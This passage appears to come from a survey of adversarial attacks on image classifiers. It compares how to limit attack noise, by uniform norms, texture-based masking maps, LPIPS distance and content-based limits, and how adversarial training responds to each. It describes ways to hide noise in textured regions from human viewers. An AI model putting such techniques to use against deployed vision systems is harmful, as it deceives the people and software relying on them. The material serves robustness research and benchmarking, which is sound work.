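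### Giving up part of the picture

In Göpfert and colleagues' trial with random strength maps, cutting the strength from 43% to 14% and then to 4% raised the number of steps from 14 to 17 and then to 86. If the number of steps were inversely proportional to strength, the two weaker maps would have needed about 43 and 150, so giving up most of the picture slowed the attack less than simple proportion predicts.

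Göpfert and colleagues' explanation is that a convolutional network's output depends less on where a feature is than on how strongly it appears, so the attack can build up misleading features wherever it is allowed to change pixels. But they used only one map at each strength, so chance may also have affected the result, since an attack needs fewer steps when its map happens to cover important pixels.

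Gravel could hide the changes made in 17 steps of about one level each, but the changes made in 86 such steps could be four times its estimated limit. An attacker who wants to hide the noise can therefore leave much of the picture unchanged, but not almost all of it.

Ho and Wookey's attack looked worse on smooth images because it could use few of their pixels. They compared each pixel with the average of its left and right neighbours and with the average of the pixels above and below it, and took the smaller difference. The attack could use a pixel only if this difference was more than about 2.5 levels in at least one colour channel. For most of the 100 images, Ho and Wookey couldn't see the ordinary attack's noise, so hiding it had no benefit.

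They suggest allowing small changes in smooth regions instead of none, and the sky-and-gravel estimate supports this. Averaged over a whole picture with 5% gravel, the sky can hide 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 levels of change and the gravel only 0.05 × 22 = 1.1. An attack that leaves the sky unchanged gives up more than 70% of the change it could have hidden.

The network also relies on some regions more than others. On CIFAR-10, *Don't Waste the Noise* raised the share of noise in the most important tenth of the image from 11% to 28%, and the attack's success rate rose from 10.2% to 20.6%. If a network recognises a plate mainly by its plain white surface, moving the noise to the patterned tablecloth could weaken the attack far more than you would expect from the lost area. In an image of a furry animal, the important region may also be the one that hides noise best.

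Spreading the noise to avoid conspicuous pixels reduces an attack's success less, at least on ordinary networks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a typical attack kept 95% of its success when no pixel value could change by more than 8 levels, but at least one attack needed a limit of 64 to keep 99%. For adversarially trained networks, the limit depended much more on how much success the attacker wanted to keep.

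### Does texture also hide noise from the network?

All these estimates assume that a change of one level affects the network as much on gravel as on sky. If texture masks noise for the network too, hiding noise in textured regions weakens the attack more than estimated.

In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models with patterns from vision laboratories. Most were foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections and then used for many tasks. Six of the nine tests measured detection of patterns on plain backgrounds, two measured masking, and one measured contrast constancy.

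In the detection and masking tests, each model received two pictures that differed only by an added pattern. Its image encoder turned each picture into a long list of numbers, called features. Cai and colleagues measured the difference as the angle between the two lists:

S = (1/π) · arccos(F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|))

F₁ and F₂ are the features of the two pictures, and S is 0 if they point in the same direction. The scores are correlations like those in Hammou and colleagues' tests of image metrics, with contrasts from half to double the human threshold and S in place of the metric's output. A score near 1 again means a close match to human vision.

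| Model | Detection on a plain background | Grating masker | Noise masker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, no encoder | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14 with registers) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B) | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32, trained by OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| SAM (ViT-H) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

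The best versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched human masking better than ColorVideoVDP, which has masking built in. However, two OpenCLIP models with the same architecture but different training scored 0.88 and 0.40 with a grating masker, so human-like masking is not a general property of such networks. On plain backgrounds, DINOv2 did no better than a direct comparison of pixel values.

Cai and colleagues suggest that models learn masking because photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds. They offer this as a conjecture because their tests can't identify causes.

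If a network's masking matched human masking exactly, even for adversarial noise, an attacker would gain nothing by moving noise into texture. A change of 22 levels on gravel would affect the network's features only as much as a change of 3 levels on sky.

But Cai and colleagues used regular patterns, with gratings or random noise as maskers. An attacker searches for the pattern that most misleads the network, and texture may weaken the network's response to a typical pattern but not to that one. The angle between features also doesn't show whether they moved towards a wrong class. Göpfert and colleagues' texture-based attack reached 99% certainty on all 80 photographs, so texture didn't protect Inception v3, although that network was not among the 45 models.

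A direct test would run the same attack, with the same limit, on equal areas of smooth surface and texture, and compare how much the loss rises. It would need many pictures, because the texture might cover the object the network is meant to recognise.

### The case for limits that follow visibility

Croce and Hein object to a single limit because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. People notice almost any variation in a sky, so hiding changes there requires a very small limit across the whole picture.

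The usual limit of 8 levels allows visible noise in the sky but excludes larger changes that would be hidden in gravel. A network can therefore fail the test because of noise that anyone would notice, or pass it and still be vulnerable to changes of 20 levels hidden in texture. Limits based on visibility would make the test easier on smooth pictures and harder on heavily textured ones.

Adversarial training can use such limits too. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks that followed their σ-map, which allows larger changes in texture. The table compares its accuracy under attack with that of networks trained in other ways. The σ-map attacks could change up to 100 pixels, and the last attack listed could give any 10 pixels any colour.

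| Training | Clean images | σ-PGD | σ-CornerSearch | 10 pixels, any colour (PGD₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 7.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 79.9% | 50.4% | 63.6% | 22.6% |
| L2 attacks | 80.4% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 25.4% |
| σ-map attacks | 76.2% | 62.8% | 67.6% | 6.0% |
| L0 attacks | 82.3% | 34.6% | 58.2% | 54.8% |

Training on σ-map attacks worked best against σ-map attacks, and its advantage was largest against σ-PGD, the attack used in training. Even against σ-PGD, L-infinity training achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. Against σ-CornerSearch, the σ-map network was only 1.6 percentage points better than the L2 network. The σ-map network also had the lowest accuracy on clean images and no useful protection against attacks that change a few conspicuous pixels.

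So training with a uniform limit also gives partial protection against hidden changes. Göpfert and colleagues left open how well existing defences would work against their entropy-based attack, and what a network would learn from training on it.

### Training with a learned measure of visibility

A σ-map covers only changes in pixel values. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted one limit to also cover recolouring, small distortions of shape and other changes that people overlook. They based it on LPIPS, which captures much of human masking but is less reliable for faint patterns on plain backgrounds.

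Their strongest attack maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d − ε)

where d is the LPIPS distance from the original, ε is the limit, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Within the limit there is no penalty, so the attack can choose any kind of change. For training, they used a faster version that sometimes goes over the limit.

They tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with five other kinds of attack: L-infinity, L2, changes to JPEG coefficients, small spatial distortions and recolouring. The fourth column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under all five.

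| Training | Clean images | L-infinity attack | All five attacks | LPIPS-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS-limited attacks | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

LPIPS training gave much broader protection, even though it used none of the five attacks. But the network was less accurate on clean images and under the L-infinity attack than the network trained against that attack. The LPIPS-limited attack also still fooled it almost every time, with the best network keeping 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

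Laidlaw and colleagues also compared LPIPS with human judgments. Online workers saw the original and the attacked picture for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. This supports using LPIPS to set comparable strengths for different attacks, but a correlation between averages doesn't show that LPIPS can be used to distinguish hidden from visible noise within one photograph.

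Later researchers improved on this robustness to unfamiliar attacks by adding a training penalty that keeps the network's features from varying too much. The distance measure is still a weak point. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that attackers can also fool the networks that measure perceptual distance. And when an attack goes over the limit, the nearest permitted picture is hard to find because the set of permitted pictures has an irregular shape.

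Muthukumar and colleagues propose a limit based on the content of the picture instead. Their program takes 50 training images from each of the other classes and treats the direction towards each of them as unsafe. It measures how far a change moves in each unsafe direction, as a fraction of half the distance to that image, and the largest fraction is the threat:

threat = max over u of max(0, δ · u) / g(u)

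Here δ is the change, u is an unsafe direction of length 1, and g(u) is half the distance to the image in that direction. Each direction adds one flat boundary to the set of permitted changes, so the set has a simple convex shape and existing attacks can use it.

With this measure, heavy noise and motion blur can count as safe even at an L-infinity norm of 240 levels, because people still recognise the object. The limit therefore depends only on whether the right answer stays the same, however visible the change is.

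### The case for one simple limit

Uniform norms make results easy to compare. In *σ-zero* (unrelated to the σ-map), Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) tested an L0 attack on 18 networks, many of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Against one robust CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed to change a median of 32 pixel values, compared with 52 for the best of the fast alternatives. Anyone can repeat that count without choosing a model of human vision, a screen or a viewing distance. But the count doesn't measure visibility, because the attack can change each value by any amount.

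Robustness is also easier to prove when the set of permitted changes has a simple shape, such as the box that an L-infinity limit defines. A proof covers every permitted change, whereas testing a network with attacks can only show that those attacks failed.

This is a strong objection to an LPIPS limit but a weak one to a masking map. If a program calculates the map mᵢ once from the clean picture, the rule

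−ε · mᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε · mᵢ

still defines a box, only with sides of different lengths. An attack can enforce it by clipping each pixel, and many proof methods can use a separate limit for each pixel. An additional cap on the number of changed pixels, as in Croce and Hein's attacks, would make the shape more complicated.

Agreeing on the map is harder, because existing rules give very different limits for the same gravel, and the right limits change with the screen, the room and the viewing distance. Researchers could also choose a map that makes their own defence look good. A benchmark would have to fix both the map and the viewing conditions, and its results would apply less well to someone who zooms in.

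An attack may not need to be invisible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that staying below the just noticeable difference matters less in image classification, because most attacks leave the content recognisable even when the noise is visible. A network that labels a noisy photograph of an umbrella as a slug is wrong whether or not a person can see the noise. If software sorts millions of uploads that no person checks, visible noise may do as much harm as hidden noise.

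Visibility matters more for programs that rate image quality, which Zhang and colleagues study. If people can see the noise, the picture has got worse, and a lower rating may be correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people judge visibility instead of relying on a formula. Their program makes versions of a picture with different amounts of noise, people compare each with the original, and the researchers keep the version that changes the rating most without people noticing a difference. They warn that existing JND models have mostly been tested on simple noise and compression, and that an attacker may be able to fool those models too.

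### Which limit suits which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable limit |
|---|---|
| Comparing defences, or proving robustness | One norm with a fixed budget |
| Finding how strong an attack can get before a viewer notices | A masking map for a stated screen and distance, checked with people |
| Training against many kinds of subtle change | LPIPS, with separate tests on several attacks |
| Protecting a system whose images nobody inspects | Any change that leaves the correct answer the same |
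| Testing a program that rates image quality | Changes that people have failed to notice |

Researchers can use a uniform limit without claiming that the noise is hidden. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does this for attacks on models that process images and text. It reports results at limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892 at 8 levels. The paper makes "no claim of invisibility", and on close inspection the noise was visible in a minority of the pictures.

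For comparison, it gives an LPIPS of 0.074 for cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it. A slight shift can produce a large LPIPS distance and still be almost impossible to see, so this comparison doesn't show that the noise is mild.

A benchmark that already uses a limit of 8 levels could add a second test based on a masking map. The original result would remain comparable with earlier work. A network that did well with the uniform limit but badly with the map would be vulnerable to changes in textured regions that the usual test leaves out.
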